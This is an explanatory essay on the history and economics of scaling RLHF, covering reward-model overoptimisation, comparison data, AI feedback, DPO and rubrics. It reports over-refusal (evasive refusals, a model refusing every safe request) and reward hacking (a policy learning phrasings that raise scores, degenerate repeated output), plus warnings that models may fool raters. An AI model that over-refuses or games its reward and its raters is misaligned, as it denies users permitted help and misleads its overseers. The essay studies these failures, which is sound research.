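Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much such updates help. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is β × d × ln k higher than with one round. In the PPO example, two rounds would raise it from 1.48 to 2.50. The researchers had not tested this and expected it to fail when k is large, but it fits what Anthropic and Meta found. It also means that further optimisation depends on more human judgement, because raters have to judge the new policy's answers.

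### More comparisons, slower gains

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686 on new pairs, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

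In Anthropic's data, reward model accuracy rose by very roughly the same amount each time the number of comparisons doubled. Meta, which had far more data, retrained reward models of several sizes as weekly batches of comparisons came in. Accuracy was still rising at the end, and Meta concluded that more comparisons would have helped. Larger models were also more accurate with the same data.

The final helpfulness model still predicted only 63.2% of raters' choices on Meta's helpfulness test, partly because many of the pairs contained responses of similar quality. Meta argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model produces a better chatbot. This is plausible, but accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not measure how well a reward model withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss withstand it equally well.

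They also found no simple formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed that the best true reward a developer can reach grows with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

Their explanation treats the quality of answers as random draws from a bell curve. Comparisons help a developer find the best answers among those compared. The best of m draws lies, on average, about σ × √(2 ln m) above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. Each new draw could be the best so far, but this happens less and less often. The researchers proved an upper limit for this simplified setting:

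gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While the KL is smaller than the logarithm, the policy has not moved far enough to use everything in the comparisons. Once the KL exceeds the logarithm, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. The distance a policy can safely move therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL.

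To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiments are stronger evidence that gains slow down than that they follow this exact curve. The pattern held when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

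If the gain is exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases it by 12%, and going on to a million adds another 10%. At the $2.50 per comparison assumed earlier, that last step costs $2.25 million. Buying more comparisons of the same kind is therefore an expensive way to improve an assistant, though a large company might still think it worthwhile, since small differences in quality matter when products compete.

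Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a method that reweights existing answers, and did not train any policies. Their limit also assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about how good they are.

### More prompts and larger policies

Reinforcement learning also uses prompts for which nobody has compared answers. These prompts are much cheaper to collect than comparisons, so a developer might hope to improve an assistant by adding more of them.

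Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested how RLHF scales with models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, mostly on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose steadily, but benchmark scores improved quickly at first and then hardly at all.

Extra computing power brought small gains too. With four answers sampled per prompt, PPO raised the policy's average benchmark score from 50.7 to 52.3 using a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and to 53.5 using one with 32 billion. Sampling 16 answers instead of four raised those scores only to 53.0 and 53.6. The smaller reward model did better on a test of general chat, and Hou and colleagues suspected that the larger one had fitted the noise in people's preferences.

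Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter policy. A larger policy starts from a higher score, so it has less room to improve. Its answers may also be too good for a smaller reward model to rank reliably.

Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF does not scale as well as pretraining. The 200,000 prompts gave the policy more practice against a fixed reward model but added no new information about what people prefer, so this finding is not evidence that human judgements had stopped helping. When the team trained reward models on more labelled solutions to mathematics problems, the models kept getting better at picking correct answers. New problems helped more than extra solutions to the same problems. These labels marked answers as right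 or wrong, though, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tried a much larger increase in prompts, adding five million to an existing set of one million. This did not improve the model. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

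The team's reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 0.5 if the two were equally good. For tasks without a known solution, the reference was the best of several answers that the policy had generated before reinforcement learning. The reward model rated the policy's answers above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that many were worse than the references. The policy had learned phrasings that raised the score without improving the answer, which is called reward hacking. The hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

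Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. On these prompts the policy still had something to learn and had found fewer ways to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The unfiltered prompts had mainly given it more chances to do so. The team also began training with code, which a program can test, then added mathematics and finally everything else. Together, the changes beat training on the original million prompts by 1.1 points on one of the team's test sets, a modest gain that came from using less of the new data.

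### Choosing which answers to compare

Google DeepMind tried to get more out of each comparison. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways, each using one comparison per prompt:

| Method | Source of the answers | When training happens | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after collecting every comparison | Random |
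| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | From scratch after every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | The current policy | A small update after every 64 comparisons | Random, from 16 answers |
| Information-directed | The current policy | A small update after every 64 comparisons | The most informative pair, from 16 answers |

Periodic training resembles what Anthropic and Meta did. Shorter rounds work better, but retraining from scratch each time takes a lot of computing power. The online method avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing reward model and policy a little after each batch.

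With earlier online methods, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed, which the researchers call "tanking". Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided the worst of the collapse, but gave poorer results than the researchers' own solution.

In their method, the training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats another answer, minus one half. If the reward model predicts that A beats B 70% of the time, A gets +0.2 and B gets −0.2. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they called an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. With a nudge of 0.01, A would get +0.21 and B −0.19.

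Asghari and colleagues do not explain in detail why it works. One plausible reason is that when training makes a bad answer less likely, its probability may shift to a worse one. Raising the probability of an answer that the policy wrote is safer. Hou and colleagues had used a similar trick, shrinking negative rewards to keep training stable.

The information-directed method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty. The team attached 100 small networks with different random starting values to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Each network predicts which of two answers the rater would prefer. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and the program sends the rater the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.

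Picking the most informative pair is different from picking the closest pair. If all 100 networks give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred, the two answers are probably about equally good, and a rater's choice would be close to a coin toss. If half the networks say 90% and the other half say 10%, the rater's choice will show which half is wrong. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

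Christiano and colleagues had tried a cruder way of choosing pairs in 2017, with mixed results. DeepMind had much better results with its information-directed method, which used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. The online method with random pairs also did much better than offline training, so part of the improvement came from fresh answers and part from choosing the pairs.

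### What the thousandfold figure means

Asghari and colleagues also estimate that their method would need only a million comparisons to match offline training with a billion. Nobody has run either experiment. The team fitted this curve to its results and extended it:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted numbers. The exponent b has a large effect when n is large. Halving the share of losses takes 32 times as many comparisons if b is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if b is 0.1. A small error in either method's exponent could therefore greatly change the thousandfold figure. For offline training, the estimate extends the curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data in the experiment.

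The tenfold saving is a measured result, but it is relative to offline training, the weakest of the four methods, which leading companies had stopped relying on by 2022. The saving would be smaller compared with periodic training. The test also used simulated raters: a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same model judged the final answers, so the test rewarded fitting its preferences. Human raters can get tired, copy answers from a chatbot or shift their standards over time, and the simulation included none of these problems.

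Using human raters would bring back a problem OpenAI had in 2019, when training had to wait for the raters. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 313 batches. If 64 people work at the same time and each comparison takes five minutes, collecting them all would take about 26 hours of continuous work. This is feasible, but it leaves almost no time to check the raters' work.

Other work on choosing comparisons has found smaller benefits. Asghari and colleagues estimated that earlier methods reduced the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to five. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) encouraged an 8-billion-parameter model to explore kinds of answers that earlier comparisons had covered poorly. After three rounds, its win rate on general prompts was 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary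 online training. This study also used simulated raters.

These results may be closer than they look, because "ten times fewer labels" and "slightly better answers" can describe the same improvement. When extra comparisons add little, matching a small gain in quality can take many more of them. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, a method that improves the gain by 12% at 10,000 comparisons does as well as collecting 90,000 more.

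### Scarce or poorly used

This evidence suggests that poor use of comparisons held developers back more than a shortage of them. Most pairs were chosen at random, and many compared answers of a kind the policy no longer gave. A developer who bought more of these comparisons could expect slow gains. Anthropic's controlled test of fresher comparisons in 2022 also supports this view.

But a developer in 2022 could not have chosen to use comparisons better, because stable online training and useful estimates of uncertainty took years of further research. Missing ideas did therefore partly hold RLHF back. With the methods available at the time, the practical remedy was to send raters new answers as often as possible, which was limited by how fast people could judge them. Although the newer methods need fewer judgements, they need them even faster.

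Another limit is the gap between people's choices and what they actually want, which none of these experiments could measure. In the studies by Gao, Aouad, Asghari and Zhang, the simulated rater's choices defined what counted as a good answer. Real raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, as they did with the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues name this gap as the main thing missing from their experiments. Using each comparison more efficiently would not close the gap, and the policy would learn the raters' mistakes from fewer labels.

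## 2022 to 2025: replacing human comparisons with cheaper signals

Fresh comparisons improved assistants, but the speed of human raters limited the supply. From 2022, developers looked for cheaper substitutes. Many of these use AI feedback, in which a language model makes the judgements instead of a human rater. Another method simplified the training without changing the raters' work.

### Constitutional AI

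Anthropic first replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, where raters' choices had trained its assistant to give evasive refusals. Correcting this with human data would have required new comparisons. *Constitutional AI* instead used 16 written principles, which the company called a constitution.

In the first stage, an assistant trained only for helpfulness rewrote its own replies. When a prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant recommended an app. A program then told it to identify anything harmful in its reply, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The program next told it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against hacking. The program repeated the critique and rewrite steps for a total of four rounds per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The team then fine-tuned a base model on the rewrites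 and the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful. With large models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked almost as well.

The second stage was RLHF with a language model making some of the comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harm. Another language model was given both replies and one of 16 principles for comparing them, such as choosing the reply that a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. Its probabilities for the two options became the label. If it put 70% on the first reply, the reward model was trained to predict 70%, which worked much better than treating the first reply as the definite winner. The team added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so AI feedback made up 57% of the reward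 model's data. At the $2.50 per comparison assumed earlier, having people make the AI comparisons instead would have cost about $457,000.

Raters found the resulting assistant significantly less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness comparisons, and it was almost never evasive. But the test favoured it, because Anthropic had told these raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were harmless, while the human comparisons dated from a time when raters rewarded evasiveness. The team did not train an assistant on human comparisons made under the new instructions, so the result doesn't show that the AI was a better judge than people asked the same question.

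The question was much easier to change than with human comparisons. With too much training, the assistant became preachy or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

The method removed the need for human comparisons of harmlessness, but not of helpfulness. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and the team needed about 18,400 further human comparisons to test its models.

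### The price of an AI comparison

Anthropic had not compared human and AI feedback on equal terms. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did so at Google. They took existing pairs of answers from OpenAI's summary project and Anthropic's assistant project, and had the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model choose between them. They then trained one policy on the AI's choices and another on the original human choices, and asked people to judge the results:

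| Measure | AI choices | Human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| Replies that people rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are too small to be statistically significant. Correcting for length reduced the summary figures to 59% and 61%. In the last row, raters marked replies only as harmful or harmless, so an evasive refusal would have counted as a success.

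Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.06 with an AI and $0.67 with a human rater. The AI estimate uses GPT-4's 2023 prices and covers reading about 830 tokens and writing a short explanation, both done twice. The human estimate uses the price of Google's labelling service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. Neither estimate includes the cost of setting up the system or training raters.

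AI feedback can also remove the delay of collecting human judgements, which took Anthropic's raters a week per round. In a second version of the method, a small PaLM 2 model scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, so there was no reward model to become outdated. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small model's judgements.

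Larger AI judges agreed with people more often. The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human choices about summaries 78% of the time, compared with 74% for a smaller version and 63% for the smallest. Lee and colleagues note that people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time on the same dataset. But they tested the AI only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, so the figures don't show that it was as reliable as a person.

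### Copied errors and new ones

One objection to AI judges is that they learned from human writing, so they can only repeat people's mistakes at lower cost. This is partly true, because developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with people, and such judges tend to share people's blind spots. If raters can't tell that a medical answer is wrong, their agreement with the AI judge is no evidence that it can recognize the error.

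But AI judges also make mistakes. When Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 models each pair of summaries in both orders, the smallest model picked the same position both times in 56% of cases, usually the second. The largest did so in 18% of cases, usually the first. The researchers averaged the results from the two orders to reduce this bias, so their cost estimate includes both runs.

Rafailov and colleagues found another bias in GPT-4, which chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. They compared summaries from their own training method with summaries from PPO. People preferred their method's summaries 58% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them 47% of the time with a simple prompt. Adding a question about which summary was more concise raised GPT-4's figure to 54%, enough to change which method won.

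Lambert describes AI comparisons as low in noise but high in bias, and human comparisons as the reverse. If human raters are right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, the mistakes average out over many comparisons. If an AI judge is right on 90% of pairs but always picks the longer answer on the rest, a million more of its judgements will contain the same error, and reinforcement learning will train the chatbot to write longer answers. But a developer who notices a consistent error can often fix it by changing the judge's prompt, then relabel all the data in a day or so.

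AI feedback can also avoid some human errors. In an OpenAI experiment, raters comparing replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. Developers can give an AI judge a written rule against favouring such replies.

### Rules that add to the reward

OpenAI used written rules to make its models refuse dangerous requests without refusing safe ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the company's instructions into simple statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model reads the reply and answers yes or no to each statement. The program takes the probability of "yes" and adds a weighted sum to the ordinary reward model's score:

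total reward = reward model's score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Here each p is the probability that a statement is true, and each w is its weight. Suppose someone asks how to kill a Python process, a harmless question about a computer program. A reward model might give a helpful answer 1.0 and a refusal 0.9, so training would do little to discourage the refusal. If "the reply refuses" has a weight of −2 for safe requests and the grader assigns it a probability of 0.95, the refusal's total falls to −1.0.

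To set the weights, the team had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. The rules already implied a ranking, so no rater had to compare them. For each pair, the program minimised

loss = the larger of: 0, and 1 + worse reply's total − better reply's total

The loss is zero once the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. There are so few weights that a laptop could fit them in minutes. For the human contribution, the researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to refine the grader's prompts.

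For comparison, the team also trained a model on safety judgements from experienced raters. The first attempt refused every safe request in the test, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's comparisons. Raters had included a refusal as a bad example for only about a third of the safe prompts, which gave the reward model too few bad refusals to learn from. The researchers added refusals by hand and trained again.

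Members of the team then judged the corrected model and the others without knowing which was which:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards had only a slightly better combined score than no safety training, but they made a much larger difference on a separate set of unsafe requests from real users. An automatic check classified 69% of replies as safe with helpfulness training alone, 96% with the rules and 99.8% with human safety data. A developer more worried about dangerous answers than about unnecessary refusals might still choose the human data.

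Rule-based rewards remove the need to collect new safety comparisons whenever the policy changes, but people still have to decide the rules, and the method needs a good grader. The largest grader judged statements correctly 94% of the time, while one trained with about 0.5% as much computing power was right 75% of the time. Mu and colleagues kept the human comparisons for helpfulness, and noted that such rules would be harder to write for subjective tasks like judging an essay.

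### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) cuts a different cost. It trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and solved it for the reward:

reward = β × ln(best policy's probability / reference's probability) + β × ln Z

Z is impractical to calculate, but it is the same for all answers to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels out:

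gap = β × ln(policy's probability of chosen / reference's probability of chosen) − β × ln(policy's probability of rejected / reference's probability of rejected)

Every quantity in the gap is now easy to calculate. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−gap))

The policy acts as its own reward model. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the reference model is, and training adjusts the policy until these scores predict the raters' choices.

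In the village chess example with β at 0.1, the policy and the reference model start out identical, so the gap is 0, the predicted chance that a rater picks the honest answer is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the honest answer and halves that of the answer with the invented winner, the gap becomes 0.14, the prediction 53% and the loss 0.63. A prediction of 69%, as in the earlier example, requires a gap of 0.8, so the odds of the honest answer over the invented one must rise by a factor of about 3,000.

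As with a reward model, the policy changes most in response to pairs it currently ranks wrongly. A simpler version that doesn't weight pairs this way could make the model produce degenerate text.

DPO needs only two networks, the policy and the reference model, and the policy doesn't have to write any answers during training. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

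DPO was an advance in theory, and it made training on preferences practical for teams that could not run PPO. But it still needs just as many comparisons, so switching to it did not relieve a company's shortage of good ones. It may even depend more on fresh comparisons, because it has no reward model to score answers that nobody has compared.

### Llama 3's mixture

Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, combined several of these savings. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, after each round of human comparisons, the latest chatbot wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Meta used these answers and other material for supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO.

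This recipe uses best-of-n to make training data. The chatbot learns to imitate the winning answers, so users don't have to wait while it generates many. This also removes most of the cost of written demonstrations, since people supply the prompts and comparisons and the model writes the answers.

Meta tried PPO too, but found that DPO used less computing power on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. However, chosen and rejected answers share formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a reply, and DPO's loss pushed the probabilities of these tokens up and down at the same time. The model sometimes repeated itself or stopped abruptly, so Meta left those tokens out of the loss. It also added a small term to the loss to keep the chosen answers likely.

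Models generated most of the fine-tuning data, so Meta had to filter it. One filter used a reward model trained on human comparisons and kept answers with scores in the top quarter. The other had Llama 3 grade answers according to written instructions and kept those with full marks. The filters often selected different answers, apparently because they measured different things, and Meta got the best results on its own test by keeping every answer that passed either one.

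Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own programming answers didn't help, and could make the model worse, until Meta ran the code and used the errors to correct it. Meta still relied mainly on earlier versions of Llama 3 to write examples based on very long documents, because it considered it impractical to have people write them.

### Rubrics and mixed judgements

By 2025, developers were also using rubrics, which are checklists written for a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested them at Scale AI. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually from a reference answer, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second model checked the policy's answers against them. The simplest reward is

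reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weights were 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to tell the user to call an ambulance. An answer that misses only the important criterion scores 0.76, and one that leaves out only the ambulance advice scores 0.66, just 0.10 lower even though the omission is dangerous. The researchers found fixed weights brittle, and got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score.

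They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors:

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
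| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The test uses rubrics, so it probably favours models trained on them, but rubric training also improved scores on multiple-choice science questions. The AI-written rubrics did as well as the human ones only when the AI could see a reference answer. An expert doesn't have to compare every pair of answers, because a rubric can grade any number of new answers once it is written, but someone still has to know what a good answer contains.

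Rubrics can also be used alongside verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, such as whether the final answer is correct. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

Pooling human and AI comparisons of the same kind has worked less well. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both and saw no improvement over human comparisons alone. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) reports that training on seven synthetic comparisons for every real one could make a reward model worse, though the test was also built from human choices, which favoured human training data. Giving people and AI the tasks each does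 well seems more promising, as Anthropic did when it kept people for helpfulness and used AI for harmlessness.

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human and AI comparisons on a fixed budget. Training on AI comparisons produced high win rates at a small fraction of the cost, but adding more soon stopped helping. Human comparisons could improve the model further, although their quality varied widely between suppliers. Splitting the budget didn't combine the strengths of both. The study recommends starting with AI comparisons and paying for human ones only where the extra quality is worth the price. It used an 8-billion-parameter model to write the synthetic data, and a stronger model might raise the point at which AI comparisons stop helping.

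The leading laboratories do not publish what share of their training signal comes from people. Lambert describes industry practice as opaque, and outsiders have only indirect evidence. OpenAI's use of thousands of contractors in 2026 shows that it still paid for human judgement on a large scale, but does not reveal that share.

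## 2018 to 2024: the argument over whether scale or a missing idea was the limit

AI feedback did some of the raters' work, but it did not settle why human feedback was hard to scale. On one view, training chatbots in these years was a logistics problem, since developers knew the method, raters could judge a reply by reading it, mistakes were easy to see and correct, and each new batch of comparisons improved the product. Several prominent researchers held parts of this view, but none argued for all of it, and most also expected RLHF to fail on harder tasks.

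### The price of feedback

Paul Christiano, who led the robot and Atari experiments, writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. They therefore took no interest in the deeper problems with the idea. He worked on RLHF partly to change that. He thought that few people would study the failures of a method nobody had built, and that more ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge, would need many of the same parts.

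Christiano planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018. A prototype from 2017, built on an older kind of network, was not promising enough to scale up, and his colleagues then had to write a lot of software to work with large language models. The GPT-2 results came out in 2019. He later judged his schedule too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a research programme that assumed a model can learn what a user wants accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. The amount of feedback came first on their list of five challenges. They argued that a large enough model could learn the correct reward from unlimited data of the right kind, so the crucial question was how close developers could get on a realistic budget.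 They came close to saying that the supply of feedback was the limit, but their list also included reward hacking, which they thought might be the approach's greatest weakness, and they stressed that success was not guaranteed.

They also suggested that an AI system that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need much less feedback than one that had to learn them from scratch. Language models seem to have confirmed this. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) wrote that InstructGPT had needed about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 practice answers, few enough that people could have judged every practice answer by hand. At five minutes and $2.50 each, this would have cost $750,000. He and Christiano had considered that approach far too expensive in 2017.

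OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) puts InstructGPT's human feedback at about 20,000 hours. Divided among 40 contractors, that is 500 hours each, or about 17 weeks at 30 hours a week. Leike called the amount of feedback "pretty moderate and achievable". His comment does not support the claim that developers lacked enough comparisons to make a useful assistant. They more plausibly ran short later, when they were trying to improve one.

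### The case for doing more of the same

In OpenAI's August 2022 post, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu come closest to saying that the necessary ideas already existed. They describe "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in this kind of fine-tuning and urge other companies to invest more in it. They also say OpenAI could probably build sufficiently aligned systems "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas". However, they mean systems that could substantially speed up alignment research, which would then have to find better methods, and they do not say that RLHF would be enough for every future system.

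The post says that raters were "pretty good" at judging the answers, because most of what OpenAI's customers asked for was not very hard to check. Leike still thought so two years later. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a talk he gave after leaving OpenAI, he said that people hired to look at replies from ChatGPT or Claude can usually tell whether they are good.

Leike also argued in his 2022 essay that developers could find and correct mistakes. He wrote that a hard problem becomes more manageable once researchers have a system that works, even barely, and a measure of whether each change improves it. For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, that measure was raters' preferences, which OpenAI could use to compare training methods, settings and mixtures of data. He acknowledged that the measure missed some problems, such as unsafe replies, and expected models to learn to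 fool the raters at some point.

His optimism depended on work being easier to judge than to produce. One of his examples is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet in an experiment, separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

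Leike's essay also gives a good counterexample, nutritional supplements. Without laboratory equipment, buyers can't tell whether a supplement works, and the market is full of poor products. Similarly, if raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, training will favour answers that merely look correct.

Lambert makes the most direct case that logistics was the limit. He says the two main challenges with preference data are the cost and complexity of collecting it and the need to collect it on answers from the model being trained. But he also thinks nobody will ever completely solve the problem of modelling human preferences accurately. He sees comparisons as a stand-in for something developers can't write down. A company can therefore be short of comparisons even though no number of them would make the stand-in exact.

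Anthropic's weekly rounds are the best evidence for the claim that each new batch of comparisons improved the product, though Lambert says that buyers of comparisons don't always get the improvement they hope for.

In January 2023 Christiano wrote that imitation learning worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". One reader objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training it to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If so, ChatGPT's popularity did not depend much on human comparisons. Its quality still could have, since raters had clearly preferred InstructGPT to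 a model trained only on demonstrations.

### Expecting the method to fail later

OpenAI's 2022 post also describes a "fundamental limitation" of RLHF, its assumption that people can accurately evaluate what a system does. Few people could find every flaw in a large body of code or a scientific paper, and a model might learn to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, but considered it a building block for methods that might be.

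In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike doubted that RLHF would scale because improving an AI system does not improve the people who judge it. He also said that developers want feedback to teach a model to avoid mistakes, but the model could learn to avoid only the mistakes that people would find. The two lessons produce the same behaviour whenever the raters catch everything, so their comparisons can't show which one the model has learned. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, another 2023 interview, he called it a "widely-shared belief" that RLHF would not scale.

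Christiano had similar concerns from the start. Judging an action by its consequences is hard, and a system that turned against its operators might do serious damage before anyone could detect or correct the problem. In that case, collecting more data after errors appeared would not work. He thought it very unclear whether such problems would become fatal before AI had transformed society.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that RLHF worked well on current models but probably would not on superhuman ones. In his example, a future model proposes a long series of actions and a lot of code to help run a business, and the owner wants to know whether the plan would break the law. If people can't understand the plan, they can't say whether it is better than another. Aschenbrenner thought the problem was solvable, but that new ideas were missing and very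 little research was aimed at its core. He blamed a shortage of researchers rather than raters, and put the number working on alignment at about 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning as a whole.

These warnings are about aligning future systems that are smarter than their raters, so they are compatible with the view that logistics held back the chatbots of 2022. Leike told 80,000 Hours that work on ChatGPT's current safety problems had to continue, while his new team would study problems "that we don't really have yet". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic later made a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he called most current models "pretty well aligned".

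OpenAI studied the future problem of people rating models more capable than themselves by using a small model in place of the human raters. The researchers trained the small model on half of a dataset with correct labels. It then labelled the other half, with some mistakes, and they trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model became more accurate than the small one on a range of standard language tasks, but barely more accurate at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

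Leike said in 2024 that the experiment was some evidence that RLHF would not scale, because strong models trained by weaker judges might not use all their abilities. He also called this reasoning by analogy, since people are different from small models. The experiment does not show that ChatGPT had the same problem, and Leike still considered its raters capable.

### Karpathy's "vibe check"

Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, made an objection in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) that also applies to existing chatbots. He imagined using RLHF to train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The real AlphaGo played against itself and was rewarded for winning. With RLHF, people would instead compare two board positions at a time and choose the one they liked better. After about 100,000 choices, a reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check", and the program would learn to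 make moves that led to positions people liked.

Karpathy thought this would not have worked nearly as well as playing to win. Positions that look good may not be winning. Worse, the program would soon discover strange positions that the reward model happened to score highly. He said chatbots do the same, sometimes answering many prompts with little more than "the" repeated. Developers can add these failures to the training data, but the chatbot then finds others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

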